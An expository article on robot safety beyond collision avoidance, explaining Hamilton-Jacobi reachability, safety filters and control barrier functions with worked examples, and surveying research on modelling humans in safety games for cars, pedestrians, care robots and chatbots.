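# Defining safety for robots among people beyond collision avoidance

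## Safety as a set of states to avoid

Robot safety is the field that studies how to keep robots from harming people, animals, property and themselves. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, defines safety precisely. A designer marks some states of the robot and its surroundings as failures, and the robot counts as safe while it can still avoid all of them indefinitely. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this sense of "safety" to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs, where it meant that bad things do not happen. The mathematics of staying inside a set is older and dates to conditions that Nagumo gave in the 1940s.

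On actual robots, the state to avoid has mostly been a collision. But robots can do damage in many other ways in homes, streets and hospitals, for example by moving a desk lamp.

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, invented a case in which a household robot is asked to move a lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot has handled lamps and glassware before, and it plans a path on which its arm touches only the lamp. When it moves the lamp, the cord tightens and pulls the pitcher off the table. A robot that checks only the clearance between its arm and the pitcher can satisfy that rule and still break the pitcher. If the robot represents the cord but pulls the pitcher down anyway, it has failed either to predict the pull or to turn that prediction into a limit on the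 arm. If the camera cannot see whether the cord runs through the handle, Tsai and colleagues want the robot to look from another side or ask before it moves anything.

Researchers call this kind of problem safety "beyond collision avoidance". *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives household examples, such as coffee that overflows because the robot pours too fast, or dishes that fall because it pulls a mug too quickly out of a cupboard. *Towards Open World Robot Safety*, a talk by Bajcsy at Carnegie Mellon University, adds areas behind caution tape, which a robot should never enter even though the tape would not block it. A ban on contact would not prevent these failures, and it would also rule out tasks that require contact, such as moving a lamp.

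The other phrase, "open world", means a setting whose objects, tasks and hazards nobody can list in full before the robot starts work. Engineers of self-driving cars, by contrast, write down the conditions under which the system has to work safely, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) describe these conditions in *The Safety Filter* as an operational design domain. An equivalent list for a kitchen is hard to imagine. Tsai and colleagues define open-world safety as keeping specified safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, including those in which the robot cannot finish its task. They do not ask for protection against a physical world arranged to defeat the robot. Because the requirements are specified, someone has already decided that pitchers should not fall, even if the lamp and the cord are new. The definition does not cover hazards that nobody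 has thought of, which are a harder problem.

### Which risks

A generalist robot takes an open-ended instruction, usually in ordinary language, and carries it out using whatever its sensors supply. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, published a taxonomy of the risks from such machines in September. It has three branches:

- contextual hazards, where safety depends on the wider situation as it unfolds as well as on the robot's physical state;
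- misalignment, where the robot's behaviour goes against the values of the people affected or of society, although the user meant no harm;
- adversarial actors, meaning people who misuse the robot or attack it, for instance by editing a warning sign out of its camera images.

Contextual hazards do not have sharp boundaries. When a robot crushes a bag of chips while picking it up, Sinha and colleagues classify the failure as misalignment because the plan was right but the grip was wrong. One could as easily call it a physical hazard to the chips.

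Sinha and colleagues further divide contextual hazards into physical and semantic ones. Physical safety means keeping out of an unsafe subset of the physical states of the robot and its environment, and researchers have developed methods for it over decades. Semantic safety concerns common-sense constraints, such as not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, not giving an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and not putting a blanket on a space heater. A blanket on a heater has much the same geometry as a blanket on a chair, but the heater serves a different purpose. Sinha and colleagues treat the two kinds of safety as ends of a spectrum, measured by how much the judgement depends on context and how long a violation takes to cause harm. They consider it infeasible to list all the semantic constraints, and they leave open whether one set of methods could cover the whole spectrum.

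In 2025, Andrea Bajcsy won a five-year grant from the US National Science Foundation to formulate the problem mathematically for robots in homes, city streets and hospitals (Lindahl, 2025). The abstract for the project, "Formalizing Open World Safety for Interactive Robots", starts from the standard description of safety as a set of states. It says that this description can express almost anything in theory, but that in practice engineers have used it for collisions in controlled conditions. The project's aims include robots that assess how far to trust their own models of human behaviour and robots that revise their idea of safety when a person corrects them in words. A workshop at the robotics conference ICRA (2025) addressed the same gap, using the term "intangible" specifications. Its organisers observed that the usual methods need an explicit formula for each constraint and a known model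 of the system, while many real requirements are incomplete or are expressed through language or examples.

So the critics keep the classical definition and object to how little anyone has put into it.

### The failure set and the value of a state

The state s is a set of quantities sufficient to predict what the robot and its surroundings will do next. For a robot hand moving in a straight line, position and speed may be enough. For the lamp, the state has to include where the cord runs. An action a is anything the robot can choose at each moment, such as a motor torque. The dynamics are a rule f that gives the next state, f(s, a), from the current state and action.

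The designer then picks the failure set, the states in which the harm has already happened. Hsu and colleagues mention a car that has left the highway and an artificial limb that has forced its user's joint past its range. For calculations, a margin function ℓ(s) assigns each state s a number that is negative exactly when s is in the failure set. A common choice is the signed distance, which is the distance to the set's boundary, counted as negative inside the set.

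A state can have a positive margin and still be unsafe, and most of the theory exists because of such states. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying at a wall too fast to turn away. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no constraint now can still lead to a state from which nobody can prevent failure. The unsafe set consists of all states from which failure is unavoidable, whatever the robot does. It contains the failure set and is usually larger.

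A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The safety value function V(s) is the best result any policy can achieve from state s, where a policy's result is the lowest margin that occurs if the robot follows it forever. *CrossSafe* (2026) writes this as a maximum over policies of a minimum over time. If V(s) is negative, even the best policy passes through the failure set at some moment, so the unsafe set consists of exactly the states with V(s) < 0.

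Nobody can check infinitely many futures one at a time. Fortunately the value function also satisfies an equation that looks only one step ahead, which Nakamura and colleagues write as

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

In the safety Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, f(s, a) is the state that follows if the robot takes action a, and V(f(s, a)) is the worst margin that lies ahead from there, given the best behaviour afterwards. The maximum over a picks the safest available action, the one for which this margin is highest. The minimum then takes the lower of that margin and ℓ(s), the margin at this moment. An ordinary planning problem adds up rewards over time, so good periods can offset a bad moment. Here, a single margin below zero makes the value negative, however large the margins are at other times.

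Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the unsafe set, the safest action and V together. In continuous time, the one-step equation becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, which gives the method its name. The computation starts at the failure set and works backwards in time, collecting the states from which the system cannot avoid reaching it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two results. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the system is in failure at the end of a given period. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which it fails at any time during the period. Safety requires the tube because a failure partway through the period still counts, as when a pitcher hits the floor two seconds into a five-second period. With an unlimited period, the tube of the failure set is the unsafe set.

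Hsu and colleagues credit Rufus Isaacs, who worked alongside Bellman at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s, with the idea of replacing a yes-or-no question with a number. Isaacs studied pursuit and distinguished games of kind, in which the pursuer either catches the evader or does not, from games of degree, in which the two compete over how close the pursuer gets. He showed that solving the game of degree also solves the game of kind. Similarly, the margin function measures how close a system comes to failure, and solving for that number also determines whether it fails.

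### A bag with four states

An example with four states is small enough to work through the equation by hand. A robot holds an open bag, which can be upright, swinging, tipping or spilled. The failure set contains only the spilled state. The robot can keep an upright bag upright by holding it still. It can steady a swinging bag, or yank it and make things worse. Once the bag is tipping, every action leads to a spill, and a spilled bag stays spilled.

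| State | Margin ℓ | What the robot can bring about | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 1 | upright | 1 |
| Swinging | 0.5 | upright or tipping | 0.5 |
| Tipping | 0.2 | spilled | −1 |
| Spilled | −1 | spilled | −1 |

The computation first sets V equal to the margin everywhere, then applies the equation to each row. For the swinging bag, the better of the two successors is upright, with value 1, so V becomes min(0.5, 1) = 0.5. For the tipping bag, the only successor has value −1, so V becomes min(0.2, −1) = −1. Another round changes no values, so the computation is finished.

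In the tipping row, the bag passes a check of the failure set because nothing is on the table yet and its margin is positive, but its value is the same as that of the spilled bag. A monitor that waits for ℓ to go negative will raise the alarm only when the bag has spilled. The last chance to prevent the spill was two steps earlier, in the swinging state.

A control-invariant set is a set of states in which the robot can always choose to remain. Of the same four states, upright and swinging together form one, since each has an action that leads back into the pair. Upright alone is another. Adding tipping to the pair breaks the property, because no action from tipping keeps the robot in the set, although none of the three states is a failure. Hsu and colleagues reserve the name "safe set" for a control-invariant set that contains no failures, and the largest such set is everything outside the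 unsafe set. Small safe sets are easy to find. For example, a robot standing still in an unchanging room is in a safe set for collisions and can stay there by never moving. But Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may return a robot that does nothing, so the hard part is finding a safe set large enough to be useful.

One detail of the table has consequences for robots that learn. The equation for the upright bag reads V = min{1, V}, and any number up to 1 satisfies it. Starting from the margins happened to select the correct solution, the largest one, but a learning algorithm that starts from arbitrary guesses has no such protection. In technical terms the equation is not a contraction, meaning that repeated updates need not pull different guesses together. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which deals with safety for humanoid robots, describes the usual remedy and credits it to Fisac. With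 a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 the equation becomes

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) },

which has exactly one solution, and that solution approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, had a practical reason for wanting it: with an equation of this kind, reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, could take on systems too large for exact methods.

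Discounting can make a doomed state count as safe. With γ = 0.9, the tipping state gets a value of −0.88 instead of −1, which is harmless because it is still negative. But if the bag passes through a long chain of doomed states before it spills, each with margin 0.2, a state n steps before the spill gets the value 0.2 − 1.2 × 0.9ⁿ, which is positive from n = 18 onwards. A bag that will certainly spill in eighteen steps would therefore count as safe. At ten decisions a second, eighteen steps is less than two seconds of warning, so γ has to be much closer to 1 for hazards that develop slowly.

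Exact methods store V on a grid, which in practice limits them to about six continuous state variables, according to Hsu and colleagues. A grid with 100 points along each of six variables has a trillion cells, and a seventh variable multiplies that by a hundred. This limit partly explains why collisions came to dominate work on robot safety, since six numbers can describe distances and speeds but not the contents of a bag. One way around it is to use learned world models, which compress camera images into a description that a computer can predict with.

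### Braking before an edge

In the second example, a robot hand carries a glass along a table towards the edge at 1 metre per second, and the hand can slow down by at most 2 metres per second every second. The state is the pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the edge and v is the speed towards it. Failure means d < 0, so the margin is d.

The best the hand can do is brake as hard as possible. Stopping from speed v with deceleration b takes a distance of v²/(2b), here 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m. The worst margin on the way is the distance that remains when the hand comes to rest, so for a hand moving towards the edge

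V(d, v) = d − v²/(2b).

At 0.3 m the value is +0.05, and the hand can stop with 5 cm to spare. At 0.2 m the value is −0.05. The glass is still upright and the edge is still 20 cm away, but even under full braking the hand will cross the edge about 0.28 seconds later at roughly 0.45 m/s. Safety depends on speed as well as position. A hand at 0.2 m moving at half the speed needs only 0.0625 m to stop, so it can stop in time. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a hand moving at 2 m/s would need 1 m.

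All of this assumes that the brakes deliver 2 m/s². Suppose the load is heavier than expected, or a joint is worn, and the designer can only guarantee between 1 and 2 m/s². The hand may now need 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5 m to stop. This uncertainty enlarges the unsafe set. Every state between 0.25 m and 0.5 m at this speed moves from safe to unsafe because the designer's knowledge has changed, even though the hand, the glass and the table are the same.

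In the equation, a further variable w, which control theorists call the disturbance, stands for everything the model cannot predict within stated bounds:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) }.

The robot picks the action with the best prospects, and the analysis then assumes the worst possible disturbance for that action. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a game between two players in which the second sees the first one's choice at every instant. In one of their examples, two aircraft must stay five miles apart horizontally, and the other pilot is treated as the disturbance. A safety guarantee has to hold under the worst disturbance that could occur, even if it comes from a worn joint or a pilot who means no harm.

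Planning for the worst case can make a robot more cautious than it needs to be. If the brakes deliver the full 2 m/s², a hand that always brakes as though they might deliver only 1 m/s² stops a quarter of a metre short of where it could. The alternative is to accept a small probability of failure by putting a probability distribution on w and requiring that the robot never fail with probability at least 1 − δ. Hsu and colleagues think this suits a robot vacuum cleaner better than a car. The extreme events that matter most on a road are also improbable, so a statistical test can pass a vehicle that would fail every time one of them occurred. The choice is less obvious for a robot carrying hot drinks around a hospital ward. Both approaches still require the designer to specify what w can be.

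### Filters, fallbacks and barriers

Usually, one program handles the robot's tasks and a safety filter checks each action the program proposes, changing it only when it would lead to failure. In the bag example, the filter allows "calm" and rejects "yank", because yanking leads to a state with negative value. After a rejection, the filter switches to a fallback policy, which here means calming the bag. With the exact value function, this is the least restrictive filter possible, because it changes the robot's action only at the border of the unsafe set.

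Hsu and colleagues stress that this design is convenient because the filter does not need information about the task. The same filter can work with a program that folds laundry or a person steering by joystick, and programmers can write the task program as if the filtered robot could not fail. Every action the filter approves leads to a state from which the fallback still works, so the fallback remains available even if the robot never uses it.

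Computing V exactly is often impractical, so many filters instead simulate a fallback that an engineer already trusts. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these filters. One of them, model predictive shielding, checks at each update whether the robot could take one more step of its own plan and still reach a known safe condition using only the fallback. Suppose the fallback for the hand with reliable brakes is full braking, which stops it from full speed in 0.25 m, and the filter updates ten times a second. At 0.36 m from the edge, one more step at full speed would leave 0.26 m, which is enough to stop, so the plan continues. At 0.3 m, one more step would leave only 0.2 m, so the filter brakes immediately and the hand stops 5 cm short of the edge.

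However, the test only considers braking, which may not be part of the robot's plan. If the robot was already going to swing the hand aside in time, the filter interrupts it unnecessarily. Kim and colleagues identify this as a common source of excess caution in such filters. A variant called gatekeeper reduces it by searching for the latest moment at which switching to the fallback would still work. This allows the robot to swing the hand aside as planned if it can still brake afterwards.

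Filters that switch have another drawback, which is that they do nothing until the border and then everything at once. If the task program keeps pushing towards the edge, control can flip back and forth. Control barrier functions give a smoother correction. Such a function h is non-negative on a safe set and zero at its edge, and the robot has to satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α h,

where α is a positive constant (Ames and colleagues allow a more general increasing function in its place). While h is large it may fall quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted rate of fall shrinks with it, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. Nagumo's condition from the 1940s constrains the motion only on the boundary of the set. The newer rule extends it to the interior, where a controller can still act gently.

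For the hand, the distance d looks like the natural choice for h, and it does not work. The rate of change of d is −v, which the brakes cannot alter instantly, so the rule gives no instruction about braking. Ames and colleagues describe a construction that does: choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and let h(s) be the worst margin that occurs while the robot carries it out. With full braking as the manoeuvre this gives h = d − v²/(2b), which is the value function from before. If u is the braking the robot applies, the rule then works out as

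u ≥ b (1 − α h / v).

With b = 2 m/s², v = 1 m/s and α = 2 per second, the right-hand side is −1 m/s² at one metre from the edge, so the hand may still accelerate at up to 1 m/s². The hand must brake at 1 m/s² or more at half a metre, 1.8 m/s² at 0.3 m, and the full 2 m/s² at 0.25 m. A filter built on this rule leaves permitted actions unchanged and replaces any other action with the closest permitted one. For example, if the task program proposes braking at 0.5 m/s² when the hand is half a metre from the edge, the filter raises the braking to 1 m/s².

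Finding h is the hard part. In the braking example, the best manoeuvre was obvious and h equalled the exact value function. In general, a barrier function certifies only part of the largest safe set, and Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods for constructing one work for restricted classes of systems and scale badly. A geometric constraint such as "stay on the table" may not be enough either. Kim and colleagues point out that such a constraint does not by itself guarantee that the robot has an action that will keep it inside, as the hand at 0.2 m shows.

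### What the mathematics takes as given

A guarantee of this sort states conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failures. Some people object that such guarantees promise absolute safety, which nobody can deliver, but Hsu and colleagues call that a misreading. The calculation requires a state, a failure set, a model of the dynamics and bounds on what is uncertain. If any of these is wrong, the calculation still returns a number, with no indication of the error.

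In the lamp example, the state, the failure set, the dynamics or the bounds could be at fault. The state might record the positions of the arm, the lamp and the pitcher but not the cord, so the filter cannot distinguish two tables that call for opposite behaviour. The failure set might include contact between the arm and the pitcher but leave out a pitcher on the floor. Engineers can add that case once somebody mentions it, but a vase on the floor would still be missing. The dynamics might predict the lamp's motion correctly but leave the pitcher where it is, because no one modelled the pull of the cord. The bounds would have to cover the slack in the cord, the slipperiness of the table and the error in the camera's estimate of either. A hand near a table edge needs only one such bound, on its brakes, and an engineer can measure it before the robot leaves the factory, whereas the slack in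 a cord depends on how someone put the lamp down that morning.

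## A car merging beside a human driver: people in the safety problem

The designer also has to bound the behavior of people near the robot. The usual method treats a person as the disturbance, like the other pilot in the aircraft example, and so as an opponent in a game.

Let x be the joint state of the robot and the person, for example the positions and speeds of two cars. A policy π_R chooses the robot's actions and a policy π_H chooses the person's. The value of the state is

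V(x) = max over π_R of min over π_H of min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x_t),

where x_t is the state at time t and ℓ is the margin function, here the gap between the cars. The minimum over π_H is the only addition to the value function for a robot on its own. It picks the driving that brings the cars closest together, and the robot picks the policy whose worst case is least bad. Game theorists call such a game zero-sum, because any margin that one player gains the other loses. The imaginary opponent stands for everything the other driver could do, including her mistakes.

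If V(x) ≥ 0, the robot has a policy that keeps the margin from going negative whatever the person does, as long as all her actions belong to a set U_H that the designer fixed in advance. For a driver, U_H might contain every acceleration and steering angle the car is physically capable of. The designer does not need to know what she wants, whether she is paying attention or how likely any action is. The guarantee also requires a correct model of the motion and sensors that locate both cars accurately.

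Researchers still build on this assumption. *MADR* (2025) groups humans with wind and sensor noise as adversaries that minimise whatever the robot tries to maximise. In one test in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), a vehicle must avoid a human who moves at constant speed and steers to cause a collision.

### A merge that never happens

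Suppose a robot car needs 3 seconds to pull into a lane and get out of the way, and cannot stop partway once it has started. Another car is 36 m short of the merge point, travelling at 10 m/s. At a steady speed, the other car covers 30 m in those 3 seconds, so the robot gets in with 6 m to spare. If the driver brakes at 2 m/s² to make room, her car covers only 21 m. But if she accelerates at 3 m/s², she reaches the merge point after about 2.6 seconds, while the robot is still there.

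The minimum over π_H occurs when the human driver accelerates. The state in which the robot has just begun to merge therefore has a negative value, so the safety filter keeps the robot waiting at the line, which is safe.

Suppose the driver yields by braking at 2 m/s² to a complete stop 11 m short of the merge point. The filter still blocks the merge, because accelerating from a standstill at 3 m/s² would carry her 13.5 m in 3 seconds. She can do nothing more to yield. If the designer could guarantee that she would never accelerate at more than 1 m/s², the robot could have merged at the outset with 1.5 m to spare.

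Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, produced this behaviour in a simulated roundabout. The human driver was accommodating, but the robot car guarded against every action she could take, so it swerved unnecessarily and then abandoned the merge. Roboticists call this the "frozen robot" problem.

### How much room a pedestrian takes up

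The same pessimism is easy to measure for someone on foot. A pedestrian who can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction may be anywhere within 3 m after 1.5 seconds, which is a disc of about 28 m². Most people do not walk like that. If she keeps to one heading within 30 degrees of her current one, and to one speed between 1.2 and 1.6 m/s, she will end up in a piece of a ring between 1.8 and 2.4 m ahead of her. Its area is about 1.3 m², less than a twentieth of the disc. (If she may weave and change pace within those limits, the area grows to about 1.6 m².)

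A robot that stays out of the whole disc is more cautious than the game requires, because the game accounts for the robot's own evasive moves as the person approaches. But both calculations use the same set of human actions, so a smaller set of actions shrinks the unsafe set as well as the disc.

The drawback of the smaller set is that she may do something outside it. If she stops to answer her phone, she is 1.8 m from the nearest point of the predicted area, and a vehicle that had planned to drive through the spot she was leaving will hit her. The guarantee was conditional on her staying within the set, so it lapses completely when she doesn't. By then the robot may be in a state from which no action would help.

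### Keeping only the likely actions

Somebody therefore has to decide which human actions the robot may ignore. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, use a model of behaviour to make this choice. In their example, a person crosses a room towards one of two goals. For each goal, the model represents her likely headings as a bell curve centred on the goal's direction, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. The robot discards every action whose probability falls below a threshold and treats all the others as equally possible. It also updates its estimate of her goal as it watches her.

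The predictor discards the exact probabilities because they depend on a starting guess about her goal, which may be wrong. A person who walks straight between the two goals, towards neither, misleads a predictor that relies on the probabilities much more easily than one that uses them only to rule out movements. Planning for every possible movement is not workable in a small room. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) describes a case in which it forces the robot to leave the room entirely.

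On roads, the model can use the structure of traffic. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) sorts a car's behaviour into modes, such as a left or right turn, each with a smaller set of actions, and computes a separate safety controller for each mode. Tian and colleagues model a merge as a game in which each driver has their own aims. One driver leads, and the other follows by adapting to the leader's course. The robot infers from recent motion which role the human has taken. It drops trajectories with a probability below 0.001, finds the strongest and weakest acceleration and steering among the rest, and computes the unsafe set for that range.

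Tian and colleagues tested what happens when the robot relies completely on this model. They simulated a distracted driver who held her controls constant and ignored the robot. The robot collided with this kind of driver in 25% of the interactions when it used the smaller unsafe set, and in none when it used the full unsafe set.

### Noticing that the model has failed

One remedy is to measure, while the robot is running, how well the model is predicting this particular person. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do it with a single number. Their model assumes that a person prefers short routes to her goal, and gives an action u the probability

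P(u) ∝ exp(β Q(u)),

where Q(u) is minus the length of the route to the goal that starts with u. When β is large, almost all the probability falls on the shortest route. When β is near zero, every action is about equally likely. Economists and cognitive scientists read β as a person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues read it as the robot's confidence in its own model, because a person who seems irrational may be walking round something the robot cannot see.

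The robot keeps a probability for each of several values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule after every step the person takes. In an invented example with two values, 10 and 0.05, the person can step straight ahead, sidestep (which adds half a metre to her route) or step back (which adds two metres). The model gives the sidestep a probability of 0.7% with β = 10 and 34% with β = 0.05. If the robot starts with a probability of 50% for each value and sees one sidestep, the probability of the confident value, β = 10, drops to 2%. The predicted chance that her next step will not be straight ahead is then 64%. She must take four steps straight ahead to bring the probability of β = 10 back above 50%.

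For the experiment, 16 people walked through a room in three set-ups while a motion-capture system recorded them, which gave 48 trajectories. A simulated quadcopter then had to cross the room while the recordings played back. It rejected any planned position with more than a 1% chance of collision. Fisac and colleagues compared the updated β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10:

- When people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew about, all three versions were similarly safe and the updates did no harm.
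- When people had to walk round a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the version with updates kept a greater distance from them than either fixed version and also arrived sooner.
- When people turned towards a goal missing from the model, the distances were similar, but the version with updates was several seconds faster.

These were recordings, so nobody could react to the drone, and the model assumes that nobody would. The 1% also applies to each moment of the flight separately. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic for the flight as a whole, and they rely on constant replanning to compensate. Still, the worst-case game is of little use in this room, because no state there would count as safe. The drone's planned speed was at most 0.25 m/s in each direction, the people walked at about 1 m/s, and flying above someone's head counted as a collision, so a person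 who wanted to catch the drone always could.

Tian and colleagues applied the idea to the unsafe set. The range of likely actions narrows when the human driver behaves as the model predicts, so the unsafe set shrinks. If she behaves differently, every trajectory becomes about equally likely, the range widens, and the robot again protects itself against nearly everything. They ran 20 roundabout interactions with each type of simulated driver and counted the time steps in which the safety controller had to take over. With a driver who fitted the model, the average fell from 23.3 with the full unsafe set to 4.7. With the distracted driver it barely changed, from 42.1 to 41.7, which is the desired result. There were no collisions in either case, although 20 interactions are too few to rule out a collision rate of several per cent.

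They also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real cars. The smaller unsafe set fitted human driving much better than the full one, but drivers still entered it. Drivers even entered the smallest set the method could have produced, which Tian and colleagues computed from the actions the other driver went on to take. Part of the reason is that the calculation still allows for the other driver combining those actions in the most damaging way, while real drivers rely on each other not to.

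### A robot that expects to learn

When Tian and colleagues compute an unsafe set, they assume the robot will learn nothing more about the person, although a second later it will have seen more of her behaviour. Bansal and colleagues let the robot's estimate of her goal change within their forecast, but they use the forecast only to mark out places for the robot to avoid. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, include this future learning in the game itself. The state becomes a pair z = (x, b), where x is the physical state and b is the robot's belief, a probability for each type of person it might be facing. The dynamics then include the rule for updating the robot's belief as well as the rules for how cars and people move.

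In their example, a self-driving car approaches a person crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A pedestrian can move in either direction at up to 2 m/s, while a rider can reach 8 m/s but only in one direction. The car has to guard against the actions of every type whose current probability is at least ε. It ignores a type whose probability falls below ε, but considers it again as soon as the probability returns to that threshold.

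The safety guarantee assumes what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, which is that a person never does something that only a type the robot has nearly ruled out would do. A robot may start out convinced that nobody crosses highways, provided it has seen enough to change its estimate by the time somebody steps onto one. As ε goes to zero, the robot has to guard against all types at all times, and the game becomes the ordinary worst-case game.

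The game gets its name because the opponent can mislead the car. In one simulated run, the person alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider, so the car could not tell which she was. The car then steered left. To keep blocking it, she had to move in a direction a Segway cannot go, which showed that she was a pedestrian. A pedestrian is slow in the other direction, so the car turned right and passed in front of her. The feint to the left came out of the calculation, without anyone programming it, because information about her type was worth more at that moment than progress along the road.

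In a simplified version with five state variables, Hu and colleagues could solve the game on a grid. They ran 1,000 random trials with ε = 0.2. A robot that always acted on its best guess about the person failed in 11% of them and took 4.5 seconds on average. A robot that guarded against both types throughout never failed and took 6.3 seconds. The Deception Game robot also never failed and took 4.7 seconds. They then let the simulated person break the inference hypothesis by acting as a type that the robot had given a probability as low as 0.05. Under this condition, the Deception Game robot failed in 3.3% of trials and the fully cautious robot failed in none.

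The full version has 18 state variables, too many for a grid, so its policies are approximations computed with reinforcement learning. Each entry in the table covers 1,000 trials. "Unfinished" includes failures and trials in which the car ran out of time.

| Simulated person | Guarding against every type | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary who respects the inference hypothesis | 22.3% failed, 84.6% unfinished | 5.7% failed, 5.9% unfinished |
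| Adversary who may break it | 8.1% failed, 84.4% unfinished | 36.4% failed, 36.4% unfinished |
| Adversary who ignores the robot's belief | 7.4% failed, 81.2% unfinished | 1% failed, 1.5% unfinished |
| Walker with a goal and some randomness | 5.2% failed, 54.5% unfinished | 0.5% failed, 0.7% unfinished |

With the ordinary walker, the Deception Game robot does better on both measures. The cautious robot fails only because its policy is an approximation, and Hu and colleagues say they can offer no guarantee for policies learned this way. The second row shows that the failure rate rises from 5.7% to 36.4% when an adversary may break the assumption. Real pedestrians are not trained to exploit a robot's beliefs, so 36.4% is not a forecast of failures on a real street. But the safety case depends on the threshold ε, which the designer has to choose, for instance by checking the robot's inferences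 against a large set of recorded behaviour.

### People who give way

People also react to what the robot is about to do. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) extends the Deception Game with a predictor that takes the robot's planned movement as an input. In the paper's simulation, a robot arm and a human arm reach for two mugs and two bottles on a table. The simulated person wants a different kind of object from the robot's, so she switches to a mug if the robot clearly goes for a bottle.

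The new predictor narrowed the range of human actions the robot had to guard against to about 8, on a scale where the full physical range is 20. A predictor that ignored the robot's plan left about 12.5. Over 1,000 trials, the robot reached an object in 1.9 seconds on average, compared with 2.6 for a worst-case robot. It collided in 1.9% of trials, compared with 1.4%, a difference of five collisions that could be chance. The collision rate did not change with a person who never changed her mind, but it doubled to 3.8% with a person who always went for the object the robot seemed to want. Pandya and colleagues suggest that a robot might switch back to the worst-case controller when its predictions turn out badly, but they have not built that.

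In one run, the person is reaching for the blue bottle, sees the robot go for it, and switches to the yellow mug after 1.2 seconds. The robot finishes faster as a result. The failure set contains only collisions, so her not getting the bottle she wanted doesn't count as a failure.

### When the harm is not a collision

*Human-AI Safety*, by Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac, uses the same game but changes the losing condition. It defines safety as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs. Needs are constraints that must hold at all times, whereas a person's values belong in the objective, where an AI system can trade them off against each other. The system's actions can include what it says. In the main example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food, and the chatbot recommends a bowl. No harm has occurred yet, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave, so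 the safe reply specifies a microwave-safe one.

The full state has three parts, [s, z_AI, z_H]. The state of the outside world is s, z_AI is the AI system's internal representation of the situation, and z_H stands for the person's beliefs and intentions. The true failure set consists of combinations of s and z_H that violate a critical need, such as states in which the person is injured, financially ruined or psychologically harmed. Since no machine can observe z_H, Bajcsy and Fisac add an inferred failure set, made up of the internal states z_AI in which the system assesses that a failure may have occurred. The game then takes place entirely in the internal representation:

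V(z_AI) = max over AI policies of min over human policies of min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(z_AI at time t).

The human policies may only use actions from a predicted set that depends on z_AI, much as in the Deception Game. A theorem extends the safety filter to this setting. If the system starts in a state from which its fallback policy works, and the person takes only actions in the predicted set, the system never enters the inferred failure set, whatever its task.

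A care robot that helps a frail woman at home is a good test of the definition because it could harm her in many ways that involve no collision. The table lists four of these and what the game would need for each.

| Harm | State the robot needs | Failure set | What a designer can write down today |
|---|---|---|---|
| She falls while standing up | Her posture and balance, the robot's grip, the floor | Her hips or head hit the floor | Nearly all of it, given a model of how she moves |
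| She takes a medicine twice | Which doses she has had, and when | Two doses too close together | All of it, if every dose comes from the robot |
| Lifting hurts her | Forces on her body, old injuries, the pain she feels | More pain than she accepts | A limit on force, but pain only through what she says or shows |
| Washing humiliates her | Who is present, what she has agreed to, how she feels | She feels degraded | Rules about doors and consent, but not the feeling |

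The upper two rows fit the classical definition. They need more state variables than a car does, but a designer can name each one and test whether a given state is a failure. The lower two rows depend on z_H. Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources for such requirements: rules set at the factory, common sense extracted from a generative model, explicit feedback from the person, and needs that the system infers from her behaviour. A cap on lifting force could be a factory rule, and "not by the left shoulder" would be feedback. All four sources can help identify which states are failures. But the game also needs dynamics, a rule for how her feelings change in response to the robot's actions, and nobody can write one down for humiliation. Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned models to be used in place of such rules, and they concede that the assurances will then probably be only statistical for the foreseeable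 future.

The predicted set of human actions is also harder to define for this woman than for a driver. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that the set could exclude reckless behaviour, such as knowingly doing something harmful. A patient with dementia may try to stand on a broken hip minutes after a nurse has told her not to. If the robot's model is built on the assumption that she understood, the theorem's condition fails just when she needs help.

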